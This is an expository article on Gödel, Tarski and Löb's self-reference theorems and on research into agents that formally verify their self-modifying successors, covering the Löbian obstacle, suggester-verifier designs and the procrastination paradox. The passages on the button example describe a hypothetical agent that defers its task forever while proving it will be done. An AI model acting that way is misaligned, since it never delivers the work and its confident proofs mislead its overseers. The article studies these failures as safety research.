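# Self-Reference Obstacles from Formal Logic in Probabilistic and Logically Uncertain Reasoning

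## What Gödel, Tarski and Löb proved, and what degrees of belief might change

Self-reference obstacles are limits on what a formal system, meaning a precise language with axioms and mechanical rules of proof, can express or prove about itself. Kurt Gödel, Alfred Tarski and Martin Löb established the best-known ones between the early 1930s and 1955. A consistent system that contains ordinary arithmetic has no formula that defines truth for its own language, cannot prove its own consistency, and proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only for sentences φ that it already proves.

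In these theorems, a sentence is either true or false, and a proof either exists or doesn't. People usually hold claims with more or less confidence instead, as do many computer programs, and this includes mathematical claims that nobody has settled. Since about 2012, a small group of researchers, several of them interested in how a computer agent could reason about its own reasoning, has asked whether the limits these theorems set still apply to a reasoner who works with probabilities. The answer depends a good deal on the limit and the kind of reasoner, so the classical theorems come first, with their proofs.

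### Sentences as numbers

The standard example of a formal system is Peano Arithmetic (PA). Its axioms cover zero, the successor of a number, addition and multiplication. PA also has an induction axiom for every property its language can express: if 0 has the property, and x + 1 has it whenever x does, then every number has it. "PA proves φ" means that φ has a proof from these axioms, and "PA refutes φ" means that PA proves ¬φ, the negation of φ. A machine can check whether a given text is a proof from these axioms.

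PA's sentences are about numbers, not other sentences, so Gödel encoded sentences and proofs as numbers. He assigned each symbol a number and packed sequences of symbols into single numbers, much as a text file is one long binary number. The code number of a sentence φ is written 'φ'. Checking a proof is then a calculation, so there is an arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) that holds exactly when x codes a proof of the sentence with code y, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains. The sentence "there is an x such that Prf(x, 'φ')" expresses that φ is provable in PA, and is usually abbreviated □φ.

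If φ has a proof, PA proves □φ, because the proof has a definite code number n and PA can verify Prf(n, 'φ') by calculation. If φ has no proof, PA can verify for each particular number that it does not code a proof of φ, but PA is not guaranteed to prove the general statement that no number does.

Löb isolated three facts about the box, now called the derivability conditions. The arrow → means "if ... then".

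- D1: if PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
- D2: PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3: PA proves □φ → □□φ.

D1 is the calculation just described. D2 amounts to the fact that joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ. D3 is D1 as a theorem of PA. The proof of Löb's theorem uses no other facts about provability, so, as LessWrong's *Löb's theorem* points out, the theorem holds for every predicate that meets the conditions.

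How one describes provability matters. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser considered the property "φ has a proof, and no number smaller than that proof's code is the code of a proof of ¬φ". If PA is consistent, exactly the provable sentences have this property. Yet PA can prove that 0 = 1 lacks it, so a "consistency statement" built on Rosser's predicate is a theorem of PA. This is possible because Rosser's predicate fails the derivability conditions. A probabilistic reasoner might hope to avoid these obstacles in the same way.

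### The diagonal lemma and the liar

The tool behind all three theorems is the diagonal lemma. Let F(x) be any formula with one free variable. Then there is a sentence ψ such that PA proves

ψ ↔ F('ψ'),

where ↔ means "if and only if". Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version with extra parameters; without them the construction takes a few lines. Let e be the function that takes the code of a formula θ(x) and returns the code of θ('θ'), the sentence that results from putting θ's own code number in place of x. A machine can compute e, so PA can represent it. Let β(x) be the formula F(e(x)), and let ψ be β('β'). By the definition of β, ψ amounts to F(e('β')). But e('β') is the code of β('β'), and β('β') is ψ. So ψ is provably equivalent to F('ψ').

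Textbooks often describe ψ as a sentence that ascribes the property F to itself. The Stanford entry advises caution, since the lemma shows only that two different sentences are provably equivalent, not that they mean the same thing. The proofs use only the equivalence.

Tarski's theorem follows from the diagonal lemma. Suppose some formula True(x) of arithmetic worked as a truth predicate, so that PA proved True('φ') ↔ φ for every sentence φ. Applying the diagonal lemma to ¬True(x) yields a liar sentence L for which PA proves L ↔ ¬True('L'). But PA would also prove True('L') ↔ L, and therefore L ↔ ¬L, a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, its language has no such formula. A similar argument shows that no arithmetical formula is true of exactly the codes of true arithmetical sentences. Tarski's solution was to define truth for one language in a richer one.

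Gödel reached a version of this result first, in 1930, while trying to prove the consistency of analysis by arithmetical means. The result implies a weak form of incompleteness. Provability in PA is definable in arithmetic and truth is not, so they differ. If everything provable in PA is true, then some truths have no proof in PA.

### Two kinds of statement about all the numbers

One such truth is Gödel's sentence G, obtained by applying the diagonal lemma to "x is not provable". PA proves G ↔ ¬□G. If PA proved G, it would also prove □G by D1, and then ¬G by the equivalence. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G.

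If PA is not ω-inconsistent, it cannot refute G either, and so leaves G undecided. A theory is ω-inconsistent if it proves that some number has a property but refutes the property for each particular number 0, 1, 2 and so on. The sentence ¬G is equivalent to □G, which says that some number codes a proof of G. No number does, and PA proves this for each number separately, so PA would be ω-inconsistent if it also proved ¬G. Adding ¬G to PA as an axiom gives a theory that is ω-inconsistent but still consistent, because PA does not prove G. This theory proves the false statement that some number codes a proof of G. Its models contain the ordinary numbers followed by further "infinite" elements, one of which satisfies the formula for coding a proof of G.

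The fault is easier to recognise if the natural numbers stand for days. The reasoner is then certain that a job will get done on some day, but also certain, for each day, that it won't get done on that day.

A Π1 statement is a claim that every number passes some computable test. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example, because a program can test any given even number by checking pairs of smaller primes. If a Π1 statement is false, some number fails the test, and PA can prove that it fails by calculation. PA therefore refutes every false Π1 statement, so any Π1 statement that PA cannot decide must be true. G ("no number codes a proof of G") and the claim that PA is consistent are both Π1 statements.

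### Löb's theorem, line by line

Gödel's second theorem concerns that last claim. The sentence ¬□(0 = 1) expresses the consistency of PA, and if PA is consistent, PA does not prove it. The quickest modern proof of this result uses Löb's theorem.

Löb was answering a question that Leon Henkin had posed in 1952. Gödel's G is equivalent to its own unprovability; what about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, H ↔ □H? Nothing paradoxical threatens in either direction, so it is not obvious whether PA proves H. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, settled the matter with what is now Löb's theorem:

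If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

For the proof, assume that PA proves □φ → φ. Then PA proves each of the following lines.

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma, for a suitable sentence ψ.
2. ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is one half of line 1.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), by D1 from line 2.
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), by D2 from line 3.
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by D2 again.
6. □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
7. □ψ → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
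8. □ψ → φ, from line 7 and the assumption.
9. ψ, from line 8 and the other half of line 1.
10. □ψ, by D1 from line 9.
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

The assumption enters only at line 8. Henkin's question falls out at once: PA proves □H → H, so PA proves H.

Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is 0 = 1. PA refutes 0 = 1, so the sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent, in PA, to the consistency statement ¬□(0 = 1). If PA proved this sentence, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives the derivation in this form. Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's. If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA with ¬φ added proves that φ has no proof in PA, or equivalently that PA with ¬φ added is consistent. Since that system proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent by Gödel's theorem, so PA proves φ.

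### Why "if it is provable, it is true" does damage

The soundness schema consists of the sentences □φ → φ, one for each φ. Expressing that PA proves only truths takes a schema because a single sentence would need a truth predicate, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

Each instance looks trivial. Critch illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, which was open in 2016. Goldbach's conjecture, C, is simpler to state, and the American Institute of Mathematics lists it among the big problems that probably require new ideas. It seems one can accept "If C is provable, then C" without knowing any number theory. But if PA proved this statement, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove C, which would settle the conjecture. If PA also proved "If ¬C is provable, then ¬C", which looks just as trivial, it would prove ¬C too and be inconsistent.

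If PA's axioms are true of the numbers, every instance of the schema is still true, and a mathematician may add them all to PA as new axioms. The resulting stronger system can prove that PA is sound, but it cannot prove its own soundness. A system's soundness can be proved this way only in a stronger system, and this causes the Löbian obstacle, in which a proof-based agent has trouble approving a successor that uses the same proof system.

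The philosopher Graham Priest, writing in Inference (2021), thinks logicians have accepted this too easily. He compares Löb's proof with Curry's paradox. If we replace the box with a truth predicate and form the sentence "if this sentence is true, then A", almost the same steps prove A for any A, such as Priest's example that Julius Caesar was a frog. For truth, the usual diagnosis is that some instance of True('φ') ↔ φ must be false. Provability allows no such diagnosis, because every instance of □φ → φ is true, and Priest would even call them true by the meaning of "prove". He therefore expects a good axiom system for arithmetic to contain them. Some systems do, but they tolerate some contradictions, and modus ponens, the step from A and A → B to B, is no longer valid in them. These are serious drawbacks for a reasoner whose conclusions are supposed to guide action. Work on probabilistic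 reasoners has mostly kept classical logic and loosened the notion of belief instead.

### Probabilities on sentences

Probability theory usually assigns numbers to sets of outcomes, but for a reasoner who believes sentences, it is more natural to assign them to sentences. An assignment P is coherent if it never gives a negative number, gives every logically valid sentence probability 1, and gives "φ or ψ" probability P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever φ and ψ cannot both be true. It follows that P(¬φ) = 1 − P(φ), and that P(φ) ≤ P(ψ) if φ logically implies ψ. For a reasoner who accepts PA, we also require the axioms of PA to have probability 1, which gives every theorem of PA probability 1 too.

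A coherent probability assignment can be ω-inconsistent. Take one complete and consistent extension of PA that contains G and another that contains ¬G, and let P(φ) be the fraction of the two that contain φ. This P is coherent, and P(G) = 1/2. The sentence "some number codes a proof of G" also has probability 1/2, but "one of the numbers from 0 to n codes a proof of G" has probability 0 for every n, because no natural number codes such a proof.

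Haim Gaifman's remedy, which goes back to Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, is to require

P(some n has F) = the limit, as n grows, of P(F(0) or F(1) or ... or F(n)).

Equivalently, the probability that every number has F is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers all have it. This is the Gaifman condition. It rules out the mixture above and, in general, restricts belief to the ordinary numbers.

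For pure arithmetic, the Gaifman condition is stronger than one might want. A coherent P that satisfies it and gives PA's axioms probability 1 must give every true arithmetical sentence probability 1 and every false one 0, so it has no uncertainty about Goldbach's conjecture or anything else in arithmetic. PA decides every sentence without quantifiers ("for all", "there is") by calculation, so P gives those sentences 0 or 1 according to their truth. When a quantifier is added, the Gaifman condition makes the new sentence's probability a limit of values that are all 0 or 1, and this limit also agrees with the truth. The same argument works for each further quantifier. Since P coincides with arithmetical truth, Tarski's theorem implies that no arithmetical formula defines it. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, draw this conclusion about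 their own probability functions.

This did not trouble Gaifman and Snir much, because they were uncertain about empirical facts rather than arithmetic. Rudolf Carnap had earlier assigned probabilities to the sentences of a very small language without quantifiers. Gaifman's 1964 paper extended this to full first-order languages, and Gaifman and Snir then added "empirical" symbols to the language of arithmetic. For example, a predicate might hold of v when the v-th toss of a coin lands heads. A possible world fixes what the empirical symbols mean, and all worlds share the same arithmetic. If the coin lands heads with chance p, a particular sequence of k heads and m tails has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ. The probabilities of the simple sentences describing such sequences determine all the others through the Gaifman condition.

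The framework handles learning well. Suppose the reasoner learns, one at a time, whether each simple sentence in a list is true, and any two worlds differ on at least one sentence in the list. Gaifman and Snir prove that, with probability 1, the updated probability of any hypothesis tends to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false. They also prove that two reasoners who rule out the same possibilities at the start will, with probability 1, come to agree. They note that "with probability 1" means according to the reasoner's own initial probabilities, so the theorem offers an "inner justification" and does not defend the starting point. Mathematicians prove the theorem about the reasoner from outside, and the reasoner's own language cannot express it, so it is only loosely an early result about a reasoner's confidence in its own future beliefs.

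Thirty years later, Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, extended this work to higher-order logic, in which one can quantify over functions and properties as well as individuals. They wanted priors from which a reasoner can come to accept general laws. A prior that treats the colour of each raven as an independent fair coin toss does not allow this. After any number of black ravens, it still gives the next one probability 1/2 of being black, and it assigns probability 1 to the existence of a raven of another colour. If a prior instead satisfies the Gaifman condition and gives the law "all ravens are black" a probability above 0, the probability of the law tends to 1 as black ravens accumulate.

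Hutter and colleagues show that the Gaifman condition is incompatible with giving positive probability to every satisfiable sentence, meaning every sentence that is true in some interpretation. Doing so would avoid ruling out any logical possibility in advance. For example, ¬G, the negation of Gödel's sentence, is consistent with PA, but the condition forces its probability to 0 because the only interpretations that make PA and ¬G true together contain the extra infinite elements. Hutter and colleagues therefore require something weaker, roughly that a sentence should get positive probability if it has a model in which the language can name a witness for every difference between functions.

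### What the early systems leave out

In all of these systems, P is a function that the theorist applies to sentences from outside their language. The sentences themselves describe numbers, coins or ravens. In Gaifman and Snir's setting, arithmetic can often define the probabilities of the simplest sentences, as with the coin, but it can never define all of P. Higher-order logic lets Hutter and colleagues write theories that contain probability densities, but the language still has no symbol for μ, the degree of belief that a sentence receives. So no sentence can mention its own probability, and the liar paradox cannot be constructed. The reasoner also cannot express "I am 90% sure of φ" or "I will be more reliable tomorrow".

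The systems also assume a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of what it knows, because P distributes belief over possible worlds or interpretations. Each of these settles every sentence and obeys the laws of logic, so a theorem holds in all of them, however long its proof. No computer can reason this way. Suppose a program took any sentence φ and returned a number within 1/4 of P(φ), for some coherent P that gives PA's axioms probability 1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D that PA proves equivalent to "the program returns less than 1/2 when its input is 'D'". The program halts on D, and PA can verify the run step by step. If the output is below 1/2, then PA proves D, so P(D) = 1 and the output should have been at least 3/4. If the output is 1/2 or more, then PA refutes D, so P(D) = 0 and the output should have been at most 1/4. Both cases are contradictory, so no such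 program exists, even if P doesn't have to satisfy the Gaifman condition.

Still, there is some reason to hope that degrees of belief will help. If □φ means "φ has probability above 0.99", D2 fails, because when φ and φ → ψ each have probability 0.991, coherence guarantees only that ψ has probability at least 0.982. Löb's proof then breaks at line 4. If □φ means "φ has probability exactly 1", D2 holds again, so avoiding Löb's theorem would require D1 or D3 to fail. But one can't write down those conditions until the language has a symbol for the reasoner's own probabilities. Paul Christiano and co-authors introduced one in their 2013 probabilistic logic. Research on logical uncertainty, the uncertainty of a reasoner that has not yet computed what follows from its knowledge, addressed the other omission.

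Anyone who proposes a system of this kind faces four questions.

1. Can it state its own probabilities without contradiction? Tarski's argument is the threat, and the early systems avoid it only by keeping quiet.
2. Can it trust its own conclusions, or those of a successor that reasons in the same way? For proofs, Löb's theorem allows this only where trust adds nothing.
3. Are its beliefs about infinite sequences right? A coherent reasoner may expect an event "at some point" and rule it out at every point. The Gaifman condition prevents this, at the cost of complete knowledge of arithmetic.
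4. Can a program compute it, at least approximately? Gaifman and Snir found a trade-off here that does not depend on self-reference at all: the fewer consistent hypotheses a definable probability rules out in advance, the more complex the function has to be.

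## Agents that must prove their successors safe (2012 to 2014)

For decades Löb's theorem had little practical importance, because mathematicians can rely on the soundness of PA whether or not PA can prove it. But a computer program that can rewrite its own code needs some reason to think that a new version will serve its goals before adopting it. The new version will make decisions by its own reasoning, so if both versions reason by formal proof, the old one needs to prove that it can rely on the new one's proofs.

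### Why start with proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, set out this problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. According to Yudkowsky's 2013 post announcing the draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they refined the work with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at a workshop in November 2012, and refined it further at another in April 2013. An agent "tiles" if its way of making decisions leads it to approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which approve further ones in turn, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

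Yudkowsky started with proofs because small risks add up when a program rewrites itself many times. If each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of corrupting the program's goals, the chance that they survive 100 rewrites is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Testing each new version on sample problems leaves a risk of this kind at every step. Proofs avoid this accumulation because everything that follows from true axioms is true, however long the chain of rewrites. The axioms might be false, but that is a single risk for the whole chain. Yudkowsky did not expect a real AI to run on first-order logic, which describes few environments well outside a computer chip, but chips behave predictably enough for proofs about a program's own code to be realistic.

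In the draft, a parent agent acts only if it has proved that the action achieves its goal, or at least that nothing of importance will happen. It wants to build a child that follows the same rule. By examining the child's code, the parent can prove that the child acts only when it has proved its action acceptable, but the parent needs to know that the action is in fact acceptable. That inference requires □φ → φ. If the child uses the parent's proof system, then by Löb's theorem the parent can prove □φ → φ only for statements φ that it can already prove. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

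### The suggester and the verifier

A year later, *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) put the obstacle into a model where readers can follow the agent's argument line by line. The model builds on *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), in which the environment computes the agent and can modify it. Earlier models, such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general-purpose agent, place the agent outside its environment. AIXI assumes that its future versions will choose well. An agent inside its environment has to treat its future versions as part of that environment and work out how they will behave.

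In the model, the agent makes one observation o and then chooses one action a, each from a finite set. The number U(o, a), between 0 and 1, is the expected utility of taking action a after observing o. The agent has only a definition of U in the language of set theory. It can try to prove statements about U, but it never calculates U(o, a).

A fallback policy f gives a default action f(o) for each observation. The default could be to do nothing, which Fallenstein and Soares note is at least unlikely to destroy the world. A second component, the suggester, tries to do better. It is a clever algorithm that the designers don't fully trust. It either fails or returns an action a together with a formal proof, in some theory T, of the inequality

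U(o, a) ≥ U(o, f(o)).

A verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a, and otherwise it takes the fallback action.

Fallenstein and Soares call the inequality the "target theorem", a term from Schmidhuber's *Ultimate cognition à la Gödel* (2009). That paper describes the "Gödel machine", a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

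Even a careless or malicious suggester can do little harm in this design, because the agent acts on a suggestion only when it comes with a valid proof. Anyone who believes the theorems of T can therefore conclude that the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy.

### The argument for approving a successor

In this model, an action determines both what the agent does in the world and what code it runs next. The agent must therefore justify keeping its current code as it would any other choice.

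Suppose that action a installs a successor of the same design, with fallback policy f′, a new suggester and a verifier for a theory T′. The change could be as small as a suggester that does the same work twice as fast. Let π′(o′) be the successor's action after observing o′, and let U′ give the expected utilities at that point. The agent can approve action a if T proves each of these lines.

1. U(o, a) equals the average of U′(o′, π′(o′)) over the possible next observations o′.
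2. The average of U′(o′, f′(o′)) is at least U(o, f(o)).
3. For every o′, either π′(o′) is the fallback action f′(o′), or T′ proves that π′(o′) is at least as good as f′(o′).
4. For every o′ and every action a′, if T′ proves that U′(o′, a′) ≥ U′(o′, f′(o′)), then U′(o′, a′) ≥ U′(o′, f′(o′)).
5. For every o′, U′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ U′(o′, f′(o′)), from lines 3 and 4.
6. U(o, a) ≥ U(o, f(o)), from lines 1, 2 and 5.

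Lines 1 and 2 are assumptions about the environment. Line 1 holds because a installs the successor, so the value of a depends on what the successor does. Line 2 is the assumption that the new fallback policy would do no worse than the old one. Both averages also contain the same term for the chance that something disrupts the agent so badly that it stops turning observations into actions. The agent can establish line 3 by reading the successor's code.

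Line 4 is the soundness schema for T′, applied to statements about utility. The designers likewise assumed that the theorems of T were true when they argued that the original agent was safe. Fallenstein and Soares want the agent to be able to reuse its designers' argument.

If T′ is the same theory as T, the agent could do without line 4. It could run the new suggester on every possible observation, since there are only finitely many, and repeat each proof the suggester returned to reach the conclusion itself. But the agent would then have to do all of the successor's thinking in advance, which would make a faster successor useless. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required that a parent be able to approve a child without predicting exactly what the child will do. They called this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge.

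The mathematician Nik Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, finds the difficulty in the same place. The problem is manageable if the second agent only proves theorems, because the first agent can check its proofs one at a time. But if the second agent may act on its own, the first has to affirm in advance that *every* judgement the second might make will be correct.

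### Too much trust or too little

If the agent keeps its theory when it rewrites itself, as would be natural, then T′ = T, and T has to prove line 4 about its own proofs.

Adding the soundness schema as an axiom does not work. The diagonal lemma can be used to construct an extension of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, that asserts the soundness schema for that same extension. But such a theory proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent and proves everything. The verifier would then accept any action for which the suggester found a proof, and every action would have one.

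Limiting the schema to statements about utility does not help. By Löb's theorem, if T proves line 4 about itself, then T also proves U′(o′, a′) ≥ U′(o′, f′(o′)) for every observation and every action. T therefore proves that no action is worse than the one the new fallback policy chooses. If the fallback is to do nothing, for example, T proves that any destructive action is at least as good.

The other option is to use plain ZFC for both agents, since mathematicians generally assume that ZFC is consistent. Then line 4 has no proof, except in the useless case where ZFC already proves that every action is as good as the fallback. Without that proof, the agent can't approve the faster suggester. ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, and if it were inconsistent, a faster suggester might find a valid proof in favour of a disastrous action. The designers can dismiss this worry because they believe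 in ZFC, but the agent may act only on proofs. For the same reason, it can't use the argument to justify keeping its present code.

This result is weaker than a proof that the agent can never change. The agent may have other grounds for approving a particular successor, and it can approve one that uses a weaker theory whose soundness ZFC proves. But Fallenstein and Soares expected most of a self-improving system's changes to be modest ones that leave most of its design intact, and the Löbian obstacle affects exactly these changes.

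Gödel machines have the same problem. Fallenstein and Soares treat a Gödel machine as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to become another suggester-verifier agent, usually an identical one. It cannot justify rewriting itself into a machine with the same theory, because that again requires line 4. The fallback causes a further problem, because a Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite is strictly better than staying unchanged. If its theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might accept any policy, and that policy might by luck be the best one available. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

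### The button that nobody presses

To argue that the problem is more than a quirk of formal proofs, Fallenstein and Soares give an example in which too much trust leads to a plainly bad decision. An agent wants a certain button pressed and does not care when. In each round it has two actions. Action 1 presses the button now. Action 0 does nothing and leaves the agent's code unchanged, so that it faces the same choice in the next round. The agent might reason: "Suppose I don't press the button now. In the next round I will either press it or have an argument that it will be pressed later. Either way it will be pressed, so I can wait."

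We can make this precise with the suggester-verifier model. The observation is the same in every round, so we omit it and write U(1) and U(0) for the utilities of pressing and waiting. U(1) is 1, and U(0) is the utility of whatever the agent does in the next round. So U(0) is 1 if the agent presses the button in some later round and 0 if it never does. The fallback is to press, and the agent needs a proof of the target theorem U(0) ≥ U(1), which we call W, in order to wait.

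If T contains the soundness schema for its own proofs, it proves W as follows.

1. In the next round the agent either presses the button or waits, and if it waits, then T proves W.
2. If it presses, U(0) = 1, so W is true.
3. If it waits, T proves W, so W is true by the soundness schema.
4. W is true in both cases.

The suggester can now propose action 0 with this proof. The verifier accepts it, and the agent waits. In the next round, the agent has the same code and makes the same observation, so the suggester supplies the same proof and the agent waits again. This happens in every round, so the agent never presses the button, although each time it has a proof that it will. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, by analogy with a person who always plans to do some work later.

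The paradox also exposes T's inconsistency. The suggester's output results from a finite calculation that T can verify. T therefore proves that the agent waits in this round, and hence in every round, which means that U(0) = 0. But T has also proved W, the statement that U(0) is at least 1.

If the agent uses ZFC instead, line 3 is unavailable and this proof of W fails. As long as ZFC is consistent, no other proof of W can make the agent wait either. If the suggester returned such a proof, the agent would wait in every round, and ZFC would prove this and so refute W. The agent therefore takes the fallback action and presses the button immediately.

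W is then true, because an agent that waited for one round would press the button in the next and lose nothing. ZFC can even prove W, by going through the suggester's calculation and verifying that it ends with the agent pressing. But the suggester cannot return that proof, because then the agent would wait and W would be false.

Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC avoids the procrastination paradox. The principle that would let the agent approve a harmless rewrite would also let it wait forever. A solution to the obstacle therefore has to restore some of the agent's trust in its successors without letting it delay forever. At least two attempts had already failed to do this. Yudkowsky used a version of the button argument against one in 2013, and Fallenstein used another version against the probabilistic logic of Christiano and co-authors in 2014.

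### Does the problem depend on infinity, or on proofs?

The agent can put off pressing the button forever only if there are infinitely many rounds, because in a last round it would have no successor to rely on and would have to press. *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the Alignment Forum, traces the mistake to an endless sequence of agents, each of which considers the next one's logical system sound. A commenter there compares it to an induction without a base case. Each agent's confidence that someone will press the button depends on the next agent's, and no agent has an independent reason for that confidence. Another commenter doubted that agents could defer like this in real life, and was inclined to think it unreasonable to demand correct answers to infinite decision problems.

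This objection has some merit. An agent that prefers an earlier press to a later one has a reason not to wait, and line 2 of the argument fails for it, because pressing in the next round is worth less than pressing now. But this changes only the agent's preferences. A theory that asserts its own soundness is still inconsistent, and still proves that waiting is at least as good. The commenter who raised these doubts also gave the strongest defense of the example they could, which they credited to Soares. People see at once that they have to press the button, even when time is infinite, so a formal model that misses this fails to capture something about how people reason. This seems a fair reason to study the paradox, though it does not show that a real system would ever behave this way.

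The reliance on proofs attracted criticism from the start. One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2013 post said that the Chinese economy, or a chess program that adjusts its own scoring of positions, would serve just as well as a model of a self-improving AI. The commenter asked why anyone should work on this model when perhaps ten billion models were about equally likely to match a future AI. Yudkowsky replied that research on a hard question has to begin with some formal model, and that even a wrong one lets people say exactly what it cannot do. Yudkowsky also compared the problem to chess, arguing that someone who can't describe a method for playing perfectly with unlimited computing power is confused about the game, even though such a method is a long way from Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion in 1997.

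The button argument gives the critic a better answer because it requires no formal proofs, only an agent that trusts its successor's reasoning enough. There is also evidence that Löb's theorem causes problems outside proof theory. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) applies it to the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which philosophers, economists and computer scientists use to model agents. In these logics, "the agent believes φ" satisfies the same derivability conditions as "φ is provable", so Löb's theorem follows once the language allows self-referential sentences. One popular system, KD45, assumes that the agent never believes a contradiction, or equivalently that if the agent believes 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Löb's theorem then yields 0 = 1, so the system is inconsistent.

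Yet beliefs in these logics are still all or nothing, and agents that use probabilities face a difficulty unrelated to Löb's theorem. The 2013 draft included only an extension to expected utility, described in its abstract as "very crude", and left open how a probabilistic agent should judge changes to itself. Yudkowsky attributed the difficulty to logic being monotonic, meaning that a valid proof stays valid whatever else one learns, so a verifier can safely accept a proof from a suggester it does not trust. Probabilities can rise or fall as new facts come in, so a suggester that favours a bad action could report ten true facts that support the action and leave out the one that counts against it.

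## Partial solutions in proof-based models, and whether they carry over (2013 to 2015)

Löb's theorem stops a consistent agent from proving its own theory sound, but the agent may still be able to prove another theory sound. The theorem also doesn't settle what an agent may do once it has proved that something is provable. Between 2013 and 2015, MIRI's researchers and visitors to its workshops used these two facts to let a proof-based agent approve a successor. Each method works in a restricted sense and has a drawback.

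### A tower of theories

The simplest method gives the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the soundness schema for Tₙ, which states for each formula φ that, for every number x, if Tₙ proves φ(x), then φ(x). An agent that uses T₇ can prove that a successor using T₆ relies only on true theorems. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on down to T₀, where the argument stops. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, this agent can justify only seven rewrites. All the theories are consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that the sets built below it satisfy ZFC.

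A taller tower only postpones the end, even if the tower is infinitely tall. Mathematicians number the levels of an infinite tower with ordinals, which continue past all the finite numbers to ω, ω + 1, and so on. An agent at level ω can give its successor level one million or one trillion, but it has to pick some finite level, and each later successor gets a lower one. The levels eventually run out because every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

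The successor also loses theorems. Suppose the bottom theory is PA instead of ZFC. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster, which grows copies of part of itself after each cut. The player eventually wins, whichever heads they cut. PA proves this for each fixed height of hydra, but not for all heights at once. PA with its soundness schema added proves the general statement, because PA proves that it has a proof for every height, and the schema then implies that the player wins at every height.

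### An endless list of theories

An agent would be better off with an endless list T₀, T₁, T₂, ... in which each theory proves the next one sound. The obvious way of writing down such a list fails, even if each theory proves only that the next is consistent. Suppose every Tₙ contains PA and proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, and suppose PA can prove that this holds for every n. Let I be the sentence "every theory on the list is inconsistent". PA can carry out the following argument. If PA proves I, then every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. But every Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so every Tₙ is inconsistent, and I is true. PA therefore proves □I → I, and by Löb's theorem it proves I. Then T₀ proves both that T₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent, so T₀ is inconsistent.

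Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoided this in their 2013 draft by adding a condition. Let ψ(n) be the statement that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Their Tₙ consists of PA and the axioms "if ψ(n), then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true", one for each formula. Tₙ can verify ψ(n) for its own n by calculation, so it obtains the whole soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. But PA cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for all n, since that would prove ZFC consistent. PA therefore can't prove the general fact about the list on which the contradiction depended.

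These theories are consistent if ZFC is, but they are not sound. Adding "ψ(n) holds for every n" to each of them would bring the contradiction back, so T₀ refutes that sentence, which amounts to proving that ZFC is inconsistent. T₀ also proves, for each particular number, that the number does not code a contradiction, so it is ω-inconsistent. The button argument also applies to agents that use these theories. Each can prove the next one's theory sound, so each is certain that somebody will press the button later, and as a result nobody presses it. The logician Albert Visser devised a similar sequence, and *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) rebuilds it with the same kind of condition.

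At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Christiano and Fallenstein found a sound version. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, defines Tₙ as PA with one extra axiom:

ψ(n) → "Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".

The proof that T₀ is consistent begins in ZFC, with the assumption that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest code of a proof of a contradiction. PA proves that ψ(n) is false, so the extra axiom of Tₙ adds nothing and Tₙ is equivalent to PA. Then Tₙ₋₁ is equivalent to PA plus the consistency of PA, Tₙ₋₂ to PA plus the consistency of that theory, and so on back to T₀. ZFC proves that all of these theories are consistent. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent, or equivalently that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.

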